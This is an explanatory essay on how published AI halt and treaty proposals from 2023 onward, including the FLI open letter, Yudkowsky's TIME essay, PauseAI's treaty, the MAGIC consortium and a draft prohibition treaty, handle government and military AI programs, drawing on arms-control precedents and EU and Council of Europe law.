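# How published AI halt and treaty proposals treat government and military programs

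## How a halt proposal can include or leave out a state program

A halt proposal is a published plan to stop, cap or pause the development of artificial intelligence above some level of capability or computation. Campaign groups, researchers and AI companies have produced such plans since 2023, ranging from short open letters to draft treaties. Companies train most of the largest AI models today, but governments build AI too. A state program is AI development that a government, including its military and intelligence services, runs, funds or commissions. A halt proposal may or may not cover these programs.

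In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that a halt has to extend to all countries, because if only the cautious ones stop, the less cautious will carry on. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants a halt until someone knows how to safely build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

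The same reasoning applies to the programs within each country. Suppose two rival states close their companies' largest projects but let their defence ministries continue. Each government knows that the other's ministry still has chips and a budget, and will soon have the engineers the companies let go. Neither can see how far the other has got, so the prudent course for both is to keep going. Scher and colleagues expect every party to such a deal to want assurance that the others have no secret project.

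There is still a case for exempting ministries. A halt that covered only companies would end most of the largest projects now under way, and governments might sign sooner if the text did not cover their armed forces. The value of such a halt would depend on how quickly a ministry could take over the companies' work. A treaty can't settle that, because it depends on chips and staff.

### Training runs and compute thresholds

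A current AI model is a set of numbers called weights, and the biggest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. In a training run, a computer sets the weights by passing examples through the model, measuring how far the output is from the desired one, adjusting the weights slightly, and repeating this an enormous number of times. Using the finished model takes far less computing power per task, so most halt proposals that go into detail aim at training.

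The usual measure of a training run is the total number of arithmetical steps in it, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb puts the total at six operations for each weight and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

Training a model with 100 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens takes about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. That is close to the figure Scher and colleagues give for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs roughly 10^15 FLOP a second at its peak. Running at 40 per cent of peak, 5,000 H100s would complete the training in about a month. Many proposals therefore describe a computing site in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match its capacity.

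A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule requires monitoring or forbids the run. The MIRI draft, for example, would forbid runs above 10^24 FLOP. The count is the same whoever owns the chips, so one threshold can apply to both state and private runs. But training methods improve, so a run of a given size yields a more capable model each year, and a threshold that looks strict when the parties sign may be lax a few years later.

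### Five questions to put to any text

A reader who wants to know whether a proposal reaches a state program can put five questions to it:

1. Whom does the duty bind?
2. Do the definitions turn on the size of a training run, on the capability of the model or on the purpose of the work?
3. Which carve-outs exist, that is, clauses that take a named activity or actor out of the prohibition?
4. Is there a sanctioned project, which may continue work forbidden to everyone else?
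5. Can anyone inspect a military site?

How a proposal defines what it restricts can matter as much as the duties it imposes. A test based on size treats a ministry like any other owner of chips. A test based on capability requires someone to examine the model, and a ministry can classify both the model and the results as secret. A test based on purpose is the weakest against a state, because the same weights can summarise tax returns or pick out targets, and the purpose of a run is largely whatever the ministry declares.

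Exemptions for state programs are usually in a proposal's article on scope or its definitions, separate from the ban itself, so a broad ban doesn't by itself show that those programs are covered. A sanctioned project is also an exemption, because it lets the forbidden work continue somewhere. Inspection determines whether rival states have reason to believe the ban is being followed. If a state accepts a ban on its own military's work but keeps inspectors out of its bases, its neighbours have only its word that it is complying.

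### Three clauses applied to one ministry

In a hypothetical case, a defence ministry trains a model on 5,000 H100 chips at an air base. The government owns the chips, ministry staff do the work, and the run uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Three invented clauses all concern training above 10^24 FLOP and differ only in who has to obey them.

A clause worded "No company shall train" does not stop a government ministry from training a model, because a ministry is not a company. The clause would stop a contractor hired to do the training, but the ministry could get around this by employing the engineers directly. The clause also leaves out national laboratories and public universities. Whether it covers state-owned firms could be disputed in court.

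The clause "Each Party shall prohibit training by entities in its jurisdiction" requires the state to pass a law or issue an order against other people's training. A government ministry may or may not count as one of these entities. The ministry could argue that the clause separates the Party that prohibits from the entities that obey, and that a drafter who meant to restrain the Party itself could easily have said so. It could also argue that in several legal systems a statute binds the government only if it names the government or clearly implies that the government is bound. But "entity" is a broad word that legislators have used for public bodies. The European Union's AI Act, for example, refers to an entity that might be "public or private". Exempting every ministry would also defeat much of the purpose of a halt. Both readings are reasonable, and a government that wanted to continue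 training would choose the one that exempts its ministries.

The words "in its jurisdiction" leave another gap. The ministry might rent a data centre in an allied country or build one at an overseas base, and then dispute whose jurisdiction applied.

A treaty clause that says "No Party shall train or permit training" covers a government ministry, because international law treats the acts of a state's organs, including its army, as acts of the state. The word "permit" extends the ban to contractors and private companies. The remaining disputes are over other parts of the text. The ministry could split the work into training runs below the threshold, unless the definition adds them together, or it could buy a finished model from a state that never signed.

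| Who trains above the threshold | "No company shall train" | "Each Party shall prohibit training by entities in its jurisdiction" | "No Party shall train or permit training" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry's own staff | Free to continue | Open to argument | Forbidden |
| A company under contract to the ministry | Forbidden | Forbidden, though the ministry may claim the work as its own | Forbidden |
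| A company on its own account | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### The nuclear and chemical treaties

Arms control offers two models for dealing with states that already have what a treaty restricts. The older is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, whose text is available from UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office. It separates nuclear-weapon states, which had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, from all others. There are five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Under Article I, they promise not to hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without them to get them. Under Article II, the other parties promise not to make, receive or otherwise acquire them.

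No article of the treaty requires the five nuclear-weapon states to give up their arsenals by any date. Article VI only obliges all parties to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Only the non-nuclear-weapon states must accept inspection under the safeguards in Article III. Each of the five can also block an amendment, because it needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the treaty. Any party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

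An AI treaty on this pattern would let states that had passed some threshold by a cut-off date keep their programs, and forbid other states from starting one. States just short of the threshold would have a strong reason to try to reach it before the date, or to stay out of the treaty.

Two pieces of the nuclear wording would still improve the invented clauses above. Safeguards apply to nuclear material within a state's territory, "under its jurisdiction, or carried out under its control anywhere", and the last of these phrases would cover the rented data centre abroad. The words "receive" and "otherwise acquire" in Article II would cover the purchase of a finished model.

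The Chemical Weapons Convention has no privileged class of states. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a guide from the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, the general obligations in Article I fall on each State Party, and Article IV requires the parties to destroy their chemical weapons. Armed forces are the most likely to hold such weapons, so this duty applies to them first. Each state must also declare what it has within 30 days of the convention taking effect for it. If one party suspects another of breaking the agreement at a site, it can request a challenge inspection there at short notice. The parties have accepted these inspections "any time, anywhere", with no right of refusal.

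Both treaties, though different, start with the state and its weapons. The invented clause "No Party shall train or permit training" follows the chemical model. Legislators writing rules for AI have so far started instead with products, services and individual rights, and have generally left out the military.

### What existing AI law does with the military

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates the safety of AI systems but does not cap their development. Article 2 sets the Act's scope, and its third paragraph, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes AI systems that are placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whatever type of entity does the work, so it covers contractors as well as ministries. The same paragraph leaves member states' powers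 over national security unchanged.

The exclusion applies only when a model is used "exclusively" for an excluded purpose. The Act does not apply to the imagined ministry's model while it is used only at the air base, but if the ministry lent it to the tax office, the exclusion would not cover that use.

According to the Act's preamble, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, the exclusion rests on the article of the EU treaties that reserves national security to the member states, and on the special character of defence policy, which is subject to public international law. The legislators thought that military AI belonged in a different body of law, and did not claim that it was harmless. Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional law, dates the provision to the final stage of negotiations between the EU institutions and warns that national security is hard to tell apart from ordinary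 public security in practice. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) replaced the second and seventh paragraphs of Article 2 and added a thirteenth, but left the third, which contains the exclusion, unchanged.

The framework convention on AI that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius covers government broadly but leaves out national defence. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states and is separate from the EU. The convention's scope article begins with public authorities and private actors who work for them. The explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) describes a public authority as any entity of public law, of any kind and at any level, so a defence ministry plainly qualifies as one.

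Three later paragraphs of the same article then let its training run out again:

- A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions.
- Research and development on systems not yet available for use is outside the convention, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
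- "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

The paragraph on research would exclude most training runs from the convention, whether a ministry or a hospital ran them. The paragraph on national security is narrower than it looks, because under the explanatory report dual-use systems remain covered insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security. The sentence on defence has no such qualification. Its drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's founding statute, which excludes defence from the organisation's work, and added that other international law still applies to military AI.

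Even this limited duty is not yet binding. The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* records the EU's ratification on 15 May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian press report from late September, reported no other ratifications. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan have signed but not ratified.

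A halt proposal that copies the usual scope article from AI legislation also copies its military exemption. If a proposal doesn't mention the military, readers are left with conflicting precedents. In arms control, a duty on states customarily binds their armed forces unless the text says otherwise, whereas AI legislation usually leaves defence outside its scope.

### Three outcomes

Published halt proposals rarely contain an express exemption like the one in the AI Act. Nearly all of them treat state programs in one of three other ways.

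A proposal covers states outright if its prohibition applies to governments, including their militaries, and no one may continue the forbidden work. The wording "No Party shall train or permit training" meets this test. So does a text that forbids the work to everyone and names governments among those who must stop. A proposal can cover states outright even if it provides no way to check compliance, such as inspecting military bases.

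A proposal is silent if its text neither includes state programs nor exempts them. "No company shall train" is silent because it leaves the ministry free to train without mentioning it. The clause about entities in a Party's jurisdiction is also silent, unless the text defines "entity" elsewhere. Silence doesn't show what the drafters wanted. Some may have assumed that governments would stop too, and others may have preferred not to raise the subject.

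The remaining outcome is a sanctioned project, in which the proposal forbids the work to everyone except one approved body. The 2023 design for an international consortium called MAGIC is an example. Every national program outside that body has to stop, including military ones, so on paper such a proposal can be as strict with a defence ministry as an outright ban. Its effect in practice depends heavily on who runs the approved body. If many states govern it jointly, no single ministry keeps a program of its own. If one government hosts it, staffs it and holds the model weights, rival governments may see little difference between the sanctioned project and a national program.

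## Public appeals for a pause, from 2023 onward

The first halt proposals to reach a wide public were appeals, whose writers wanted signatures and press attention more than legal precision. An open letter and a magazine essay came out in March 2023. A campaign group followed with a longer proposal, which it has revised several times, and a one-sentence call to prohibit superintelligence came out in October 2025. The essay expressly rules out exceptions for governments and militaries. The open letter and the one-sentence call don't mention governments or militaries as AI developers.

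### The open letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter dated 22 March 2023 from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

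The letter gives governments a supervisory role. Its signatories wanted a public, verifiable pause that included "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs couldn't arrange the pause quickly. They also wanted new regulators, public money for safety research, and official tracking of large pools of computing power. The letter doesn't mention AI that governments train themselves, whether in ministries, intelligence services or armies.

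The phrase "all AI labs" could be stretched to include state laboratories, and one signatory, Yi Zeng, worked at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a Chinese state institution. But the letter also warns against leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", which describes company executives much better than military officers.

In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, its staff wrote that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors". They mainly hoped that the AI companies then racing each other would pause and coordinate. The same staff had drafted the letter, so this is good evidence of what they meant, though they added that they were not speaking for the other signatories.

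They also answered a question about whether other countries would use the pause to catch up, writing that six months was too short for that. The same reasoning applies equally well to a defence ministry starting from nothing, but it is much weaker if the pause is extended, and the letter asked for *at least* six months.

The limit was vague. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so a ministry planning a large training run could not have checked whether its run would use more. The FAQ suggested that a pause could cover training runs above some compute threshold but gave no number.

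The Future of Life Institute's FAQs list arms control for autonomous weapons among its other work. Its *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) returned to the subject after the AI company Anthropic refused a demand from the US military. Tegmark, who chairs the institute, condemned fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of a country's own population. Both are uses of a finished model, so an army could accept limits on them and still train larger models.

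### Yudkowsky's essay in TIME

On 29 March 2023, TIME published an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, signed the open letter, but Yudkowsky declined because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like present conditions, everyone on Earth would die.

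He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on new large training runs. "There can be no exceptions, including for governments or militaries," he wrote. In the next paragraph, he proposed a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system, which would be lowered over the years as training methods improved. He again ruled out exceptions for governments and militaries.

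His view of the danger leaves little room for a military exemption, because a system that would kill everyone regardless of who built it would be no safer under military control. He also had a diplomatic reason for including the military. If the policy began in the United States, he argued, China would need to see that the Americans were not seeking an advantage. That would be hard to believe if the American halt exempted the Pentagon.

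Yudkowsky considered one exception, for AI trained only to solve problems in biology and biotechnology. A ministry with a biological defence laboratory might have tried to use it, but declaring that purpose would not have been enough. The developers also could not train the system on text from the internet, or to the point where it began talking or planning. He would have dropped the exception at once if it complicated the ban.

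Yudkowsky proposed to begin enforcement by tracking every graphics processor sold, since these chips are used to train large models. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a large cluster, he thought members should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. In an addendum of 31 March, he denied that he had proposed a nuclear first strike. He meant that members should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation by the country they attacked. He conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories, and called a strike on a non-signatory extraordinary. He cited Israel's 1981 attack on Osirak, an unfinished reactor in Iraq, as a precedent. He thought a plan that needed every country's voluntary signature would never work, but he also did not expect governments to adopt his own plan.

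By the test in the previous section, Yudkowsky's essay explicitly covers states. It would forbid the imagined ministry's training run at the air base if 5 × 10^24 FLOP counted as large, but Yudkowsky gave no threshold. He said much less about how to check whether members of the agreement complied. The airstrikes were for countries outside the agreement, and he described no inspections that would let the United States and China examine each other's military data centres.

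### PauseAI's proposal and its revisions

In the 9 October 2024 version of its proposal, the campaign group PauseAI (2024) called for a halt to training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. The group urged individual countries, especially the United States, to act immediately, but did not expect countries or companies to hold back for long if others carried on. It therefore wanted every member state of the United Nations to sign a treaty establishing the pause.

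The treaty would create an international AI safety agency, which would approve new training runs above a certain size, with one billion parameters (another word for weights) as the example. For general systems there is a higher limit, beyond which training may go ahead only if someone can guarantee safety. A model exceeds it if any one of these is true:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP;
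- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

If the ministry's model has 100 billion weights, it is a tenth of the size limit. The 5,000 chips would take about two months to reach the computation limit of 10^25 FLOP, and the ministry plans to stop after one. The run would therefore need a safety guarantee only if the ministry expected the model to be more capable than GPT-4. With recent training methods it probably would, but the ministry would hold most of the evidence.

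The approval rule covers much more. Training a model of one billion weights on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak can complete in three and a half days. A ministry that followed the rule would need an international agency's approval before training almost any language model, even for a small experiment.

PauseAI did not say whether the rule applied to government or military training. The rule made no distinction based on who owned the model, and PauseAI wrote that a superintelligence would be too powerful for "a single company or country" to control, which both suggest that government programs were included. But PauseAI wanted the proposed agency to resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are compulsory only for non-nuclear-weapon states. A government could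 copy that arrangement and still keep inspectors out of its most advanced military sites.

The group's proposed ways to verify the treaty include inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers, as well as chip tracking, energy monitoring, financial intelligence and rewards for whistleblowers. Some of these would work against a military base closed to outsiders. For instance, inspectors could look for unusual electricity use from outside the fence. But they would need the host government's consent to enter, and the proposal contains no rule for that.

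PauseAI's proposed pause excludes narrow AI, for which it gave the example of image recognition for diagnosing cancer. Software that identifies tanks in satellite photographs is narrow in the same sense, so an army could comply and still keep much of what it already uses.

The next version (PauseAI, 2025), dated 4 February 2025, used a score of 86 per cent on MMLU instead of a comparison with GPT-4. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and GPT-4's own score is close to 86 per cent. A fixed score is easier to apply than "more powerful than GPT-4", but someone still has to give the test to a government ministry's model.

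This version also proposes a different way to reach a treaty. Three international summits on AI safety had produced nothing binding, and the group now wanted a faster process that included both the United States and China and that no single country could veto. A government that wanted to protect its military program could not block the text under this process, but it could still refuse to sign. The group wanted all countries to support the treaty but did not explain how to persuade a country whose objections had been overruled. Like the 2024 version, this one does not mention state programs.

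In the text dated 5 April 2026, PauseAI (2026) named the international agency the AI Safety Agency (AISA) and kept the IAEA as its inspiration. It also added a power for a large enough coalition of countries to veto "any deployment" of a safe superhuman AI system and to object to the instructions or values its developers had given it. On an ordinary reading, "any deployment" includes deployment by an army. But the system would already exist by the time of a veto, and a ministry that had trained it in secret would have the weights.

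### The Statement on Superintelligence

In a single sentence, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of 22 October 2025 calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. A July 2026 copy shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the same petition on the site of Ekō, another campaign group.

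Several signatories have worked in defence or national security. Fortune (2025) reported that Mike Mullen signed. He is a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the US armed forces, under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. The Future of Life Institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists Susan Rice, Obama's National Security Advisor, and Jon Wolfsthal, a former senior director at the National Security Council. The institute's newsletter counted seven former members of Congress among the signatories.

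These people have left office, so their signatures commit no government. The signatures also do not show that a retired admiral wants military programs to stop, because the sentence he signed does not address such programs. Wolfsthal came closest to addressing them in his comment for the press release, where he wrote that "developers and their funders" must know that such a technology cannot escape human control before anyone unleashes it. Those funders would include any defence ministry that pays for AI development.

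The statement does not specify who must obey the prohibition or who should enact it. Governments are presumably meant to enact it, since only they can prohibit anything by law, and they could choose any of the three clauses in the previous section. A parliament could pass a statute that binds only companies, or governments could agree that no party shall develop superintelligence, which would also bind their armies. A supporter could defend either as a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

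The paragraph printed above the statement focuses mainly on companies. It cites the "stated goal" of many leading AI companies to build superintelligence within the coming decade. Companies announce such goals to attract investors and staff, but a ministry has no need to announce anything. A ban that relied on declared aims would therefore apply to companies first and might never apply to a ministry.

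The paragraph above the statement defines superintelligence as systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, whereas Hardin wrote "most". The run at the air base is lawful under either wording, because a model of that size is nowhere near superintelligence. The prohibition would matter only when the ministry's work came close to superintelligence, and the statement also sets no threshold for determining when that is.

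Stuart Russell, who signed both the 2023 letter and the statement, described the statement in the press release as a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". If legislators took his view, they would probably start from product safety law, which can easily leave out defence, as the EU's AI Act does.

| | Future of Life Institute, open letter, 2023 | TIME, essay, 2023 | PauseAI, proposal, 2024 | Future of Life Institute, statement, 2025 |
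|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | "All AI labs" and "all key actors" | Everyone, including governments and militaries | Countries and companies | No one named |
| Test for forbidden work | More powerful than GPT-4 | Large training runs, without a figure | Size, computation or capability | Capability |
| Carve-outs | None | None firmly proposed | Narrow AI | None |
| Sanctioned project | None | None | None, though the agency may approve runs | None |
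| Inspection of military sites | No provision | No provision | Data centre inspections, with no rule for military sites | No provision |

### Does a general ban include the state?

Supporters of proposals that do not mention government or military programs can argue that a ban without exceptions already covers everyone. A footnote to the open letter lists earlier technologies that society has paused, including human cloning, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which alters organisms such as viruses to give them new abilities. People who call for a ban on human cloning do not usually mean to exempt the army. Governments also carried out eugenic sterilisation and funded much of the gain-of-function research, so a halt in those cases had to include state work.

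This is a fair reading of the 2025 statement, which would prohibit an activity and names no group. It is less convincing for the open letter, which names "all AI labs", a group the institute's staff then described mainly as companies. Ordinary meaning also has limited force in legal drafting, because a legislator who wanted to exempt the armed forces could cite the AI Act to argue that such an exemption is normal.

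Supporters can also say that an appeal, unlike a legal draft, has to persuade people in a minute or two, and that specialists can settle its scope afterwards. To some extent, specialists have done so. A group drafted a treaty to cap training computation in the autumn of 2023, and Scher and colleagues offered their agreement to show what the prohibition in the 2025 statement could look like in practice.

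But a proposal can include governments in very few words. Yudkowsky did so in one sentence of ten words. Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare* (2026) also includes them in its main demand, which is about as short as the 2025 statement. Its signatories call on "tech companies and states" to stop supplying AI for the military kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The demand concerns how AI is used, so the ministry could complete its training run without defying it.

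A wish for broad support may explain the omission of the military better than the text's length does. The people who signed in 2025 range from Steve Bannon, a strategist allied with Donald Trump, to Susan Rice. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another signatory, said in the press release that he wants AI tools that "strengthen national security". An explicit reference to the armed forces might have kept some of these people from signing. If so, the campaign had a sensible reason to avoid the subject, but the signatures are weak evidence of support for a halt that includes the military.

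### When the laboratories comply and the state does not

If every leading AI company had stopped training in April 2023, let auditors in and kept the pause for six months, the companies would have done what the open letter asked, but a defence ministry could still have rented their idle chips, hired their engineers and begun a training run larger than GPT-4's. A critic could have pointed out that the pause was meant to include "all key actors", but the ministry was not a key actor when the letter was written. The letter's fallback was a government moratorium if the labs failed to pause, which would not have helped much when the labs had paused and a government was doing the training.

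The institute's answer about catching up is reasonable if a ministry has to order chips and recruit staff from scratch, but less reassuring if the ministry can take over a company's staff and equipment. Under an open-ended prohibition like the one in the 2025 statement, even a slow ministry would have time to catch up.

*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, a commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, argues that states drive the AI race because they fear dependency, surprise and strategic inferiority. A pause assumes that they will restrain a technology they associate with survival and military advantage. If that is right, appeals to laboratories are addressed to the wrong people. In 2023, by contrast, the institute's staff wrote that the labs probably wanted a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue.

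PauseAI's proposed treaty would be harder for a ministry to evade. Its approval rule applies to new training runs above a certain size, regardless of who conducts them, so a ministry that carried out such a run without approval would put its own state in breach. This depends on negotiators keeping the rule as broad as PauseAI wrote it, and a government with a military program would have good reason to ask for an exemption during the negotiations.

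## Two designs from autumn 2023: one exempt consortium, or a cap on everyone

In October and November 2023, around the time of the first international summit on AI safety, Andrea Miotti, who worked for the AI company Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, co-wrote two plans for a worldwide ban on training runs above a set amount of computation. The October paper exempts one international consortium. The draft treaty that followed in November has no such exemption, and it includes military development among the things a state must prohibit.

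### A consortium with a monopoly

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that outperforms people at most kinds of work. The consortium's member countries would impose a moratorium on everyone else.

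Hausenloy and colleagues' first argument for a monopoly is that many plans for regulating AI test a model too late. These plans rely on testing a model once it exists, but it can gain dangerous abilities while it is still in training. Hausenloy and colleagues wanted people to watch the training as it happened and be able to abort it. They thought this was possible only if all such work took place in one closely controlled facility and stopped everywhere else.

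Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP for everyone outside MAGIC, the same figure that Scher and colleagues chose two years later. The ministry at the air base, whose training run needs 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would cross this limit on the sixth day. Training runs above a lower threshold would come under national oversight, with closer monitoring, reports and regular audits. MAGIC would have to reduce the limit as training methods improved, and Hausenloy and colleagues admitted that a limit on computation might stop working if powerful models became cheap enough to train.

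An international treaty would create the consortium. The United States and China might champion it with a first group of supporters, but every other country would need an early, credible promise that it could join too. Hausenloy and colleagues saw that openness would conflict with secrecy, so they proposed including many countries in the moratorium but few people in the research. Membership would not give a country access to the laboratory. Selection would depend on each candidate's expertise, conflicts of interest and security checks, with the aim of representing many countries. They expected countries with nobody in the laboratory to join anyway, for the economic benefits and the greater safety.

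The site would be one of the most heavily guarded on Earth, and its computers would not be connected to the internet. Staff would work in separate compartments, undergo strict background checks, and have their private lives monitored. They could go to prison for revealing classified information, and after leaving, they could not work on similar projects elsewhere. A neutral country would host the site, such as Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Hausenloy and colleagues also considered a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would allow more approaches to the research but would be harder to secure.

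MAGIC would start with models about as capable as the largest of 2023 and redesign them until researchers could prove them safe. It would move slowly towards more capable models only after that. If the proof failed, it would stop building and wait for new evidence.

MAGIC's first products would be scientific, like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A later one might help cure a cancer. MAGIC would check that a result posed no safety risk and then give it to all members, since an extra copy costs almost nothing. General-purpose systems would come last, and if member states deployed them, the profits would need to be shared fairly among the members.

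### What would happen to a military program

MAGIC would make all other development above the limit illegal, so defence ministries would have to stop their large training runs, as companies would. Hausenloy and colleagues never say this about armed forces specifically. The only military program they mention is the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb. They cite it to show that a large organisation can keep a secret, because the US military hid the nature of the work for years while as many as 130,000 people took part. But it is equally good evidence that a government can hide a secret national project, which is a problem for a plan that has to end such projects.

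The main method of enforcement would not affect the ministry. Member states would order cloud-computing providers to block any training run above the limit in their territory. This makes sense for AI companies, because almost all of them use such providers, which already track the size of the runs on their machines. But the ministry owns its 5,000 chips and keeps them on its own base, so no provider could block its runs.

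Two further measures would come closer. Members would verify each other's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues noted that comparable schemes, modelled on the IAEA, may need direct physical access to data centres, but did not discuss access to military ones. Members would also keep a directory of advanced chips and restrict exports of chips, designs and manufacturing equipment to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules. These restrictions would hurt a ministry that still had to buy its chips abroad, but would have much less effect on a country that made its own or had already filled the air base.

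Hausenloy and colleagues also left open whether members could use the consortium's results for military purposes. Their safety check is meant to catch systems that might escape control or that criminals could misuse, so an obedient system for planning air raids might pass it. Equal distribution would prevent one member from using the results to get ahead of another, but all members would gain relative to countries outside the consortium.

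Supporters often call such a body a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's founding convention bars the laboratory from work for military requirements and obliges it to make its results generally available. MAGIC could not promise to publish everything, because some of its methods might make existing models more dangerous, but the MAGIC proposal could still have included a rule against military work. Without that rule, governments might be more willing to join, because they could hope to recover some of the military value of the programs they gave up, though each would also have to consider that its rivals were hoping for the same.

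### The consortium and the cap together

Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, combined the consortium with a global cap on computation and recommended both to the governments attending the summit. The scheme has three tiers:

- Above a moratorium threshold, initially 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC may develop AI.
- Between that and a lower danger threshold, a developer must first convince a regulator certified by MAGIC that the risk of human extinction is acceptably low.
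- Below the danger threshold, development continues as usual.

The top-tier ban applies to everyone except MAGIC. For the middle tier, Miotti wrote mostly about companies. A ministry that kept its runs just under 10^24 FLOP would be in this tier, and its regulator would probably be an agency of its own government. That agency might struggle to refuse the army, or even to get the clearances it needs to examine the model.

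Miotti also wanted a "kill switch", an emergency system for halting training runs and withdrawing models from use. Officials would watch for danger, raise an alarm and contact the developer or the owner of the computers, and they would practise these steps in regular drills. In one drill he suggested, the government would call OpenAI and take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes, but he did not describe a drill in which the government was the developer.

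In his timetable, one leading country, such as the United States or the United Kingdom, would cap training at home and then draft a treaty. Other countries would see the draft at a second summit six months after the first, and most of the major AI powers would sign the treaty within a year. They would also agree to avoid "a nationalistic race to advanced AI". No such treaty existed when that year ended in November 2024.

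### The draft treaty

Miotti and Akash Wasil wrote the treaty itself, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence. The first of its fourteen articles defines two levels of computation, again called the Moratorium Threshold and the Danger Threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of such proposals, puts the treaty's starting point for regulation at 10^21 FLOP, the lowest of the four figures it compares and a thousandth of the 10^24 FLOP that Miotti recommended for the moratorium. A single H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak would reach 10^21 FLOP in about a month, and the ministry's 5,000 chips would reach it in a little over eight minutes.

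Article II requires each State Party to prohibit development above the Moratorium Threshold, whether "civilian or military". This wording addresses the main weakness of the second invented clause in the first section, "Each Party shall prohibit training by entities in its jurisdiction", under which a ministry could argue that it was not one of the entities. A ministry could hardly argue that its own training run is neither civilian nor military. Contractors do some military development, but a ban that applied only to them would leave out most of what "military" ordinarily covers.

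Parties still have a duty to prohibit training, which is different from a duty not to train. A state could order all its agencies to stay below the threshold and, if a larger run were discovered at an air base, claim that the officers there had disobeyed. Under the wording "No Party shall train", that excuse would fail because the military's acts count as the state's own. Under a duty to prohibit, the other parties would have to show that the order was a sham or that nobody had tried to enforce it.

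A court might well close this gap. In 2007, in a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that a treaty obliging states to prevent genocide also implicitly forbids them to commit it. The court reasoned that it would be absurd to require a state to prevent what its own organs remained free to do. The same reasoning fits a ban on training. But that case took fourteen years from application to judgment, and the ministry could finish its training in a month. The draft treaty has parties settle disputes through consultation, negotiation or other peaceful means they choose.

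By the definitions used here, the treaty covers state programs outright, and it does well on most of the five questions from the first section. It binds states and sets its limit by the size of the training run, not the model's capability or purpose. Article II explicitly includes the military, and no sanctioned project may continue above the threshold.

The draft treaty is weaker on inspection. Each party would report "the amount and locations of large concentrations of advanced hardware" to international authorities. When the draft appeared on an online forum, a reader pointed out that it never defines a large concentration. Without a number, a government could decide for itself whether 5,000 chips qualified. Even with a number, a state that intended to cheat would leave a site such as an air base off its list, and others would have to find it.

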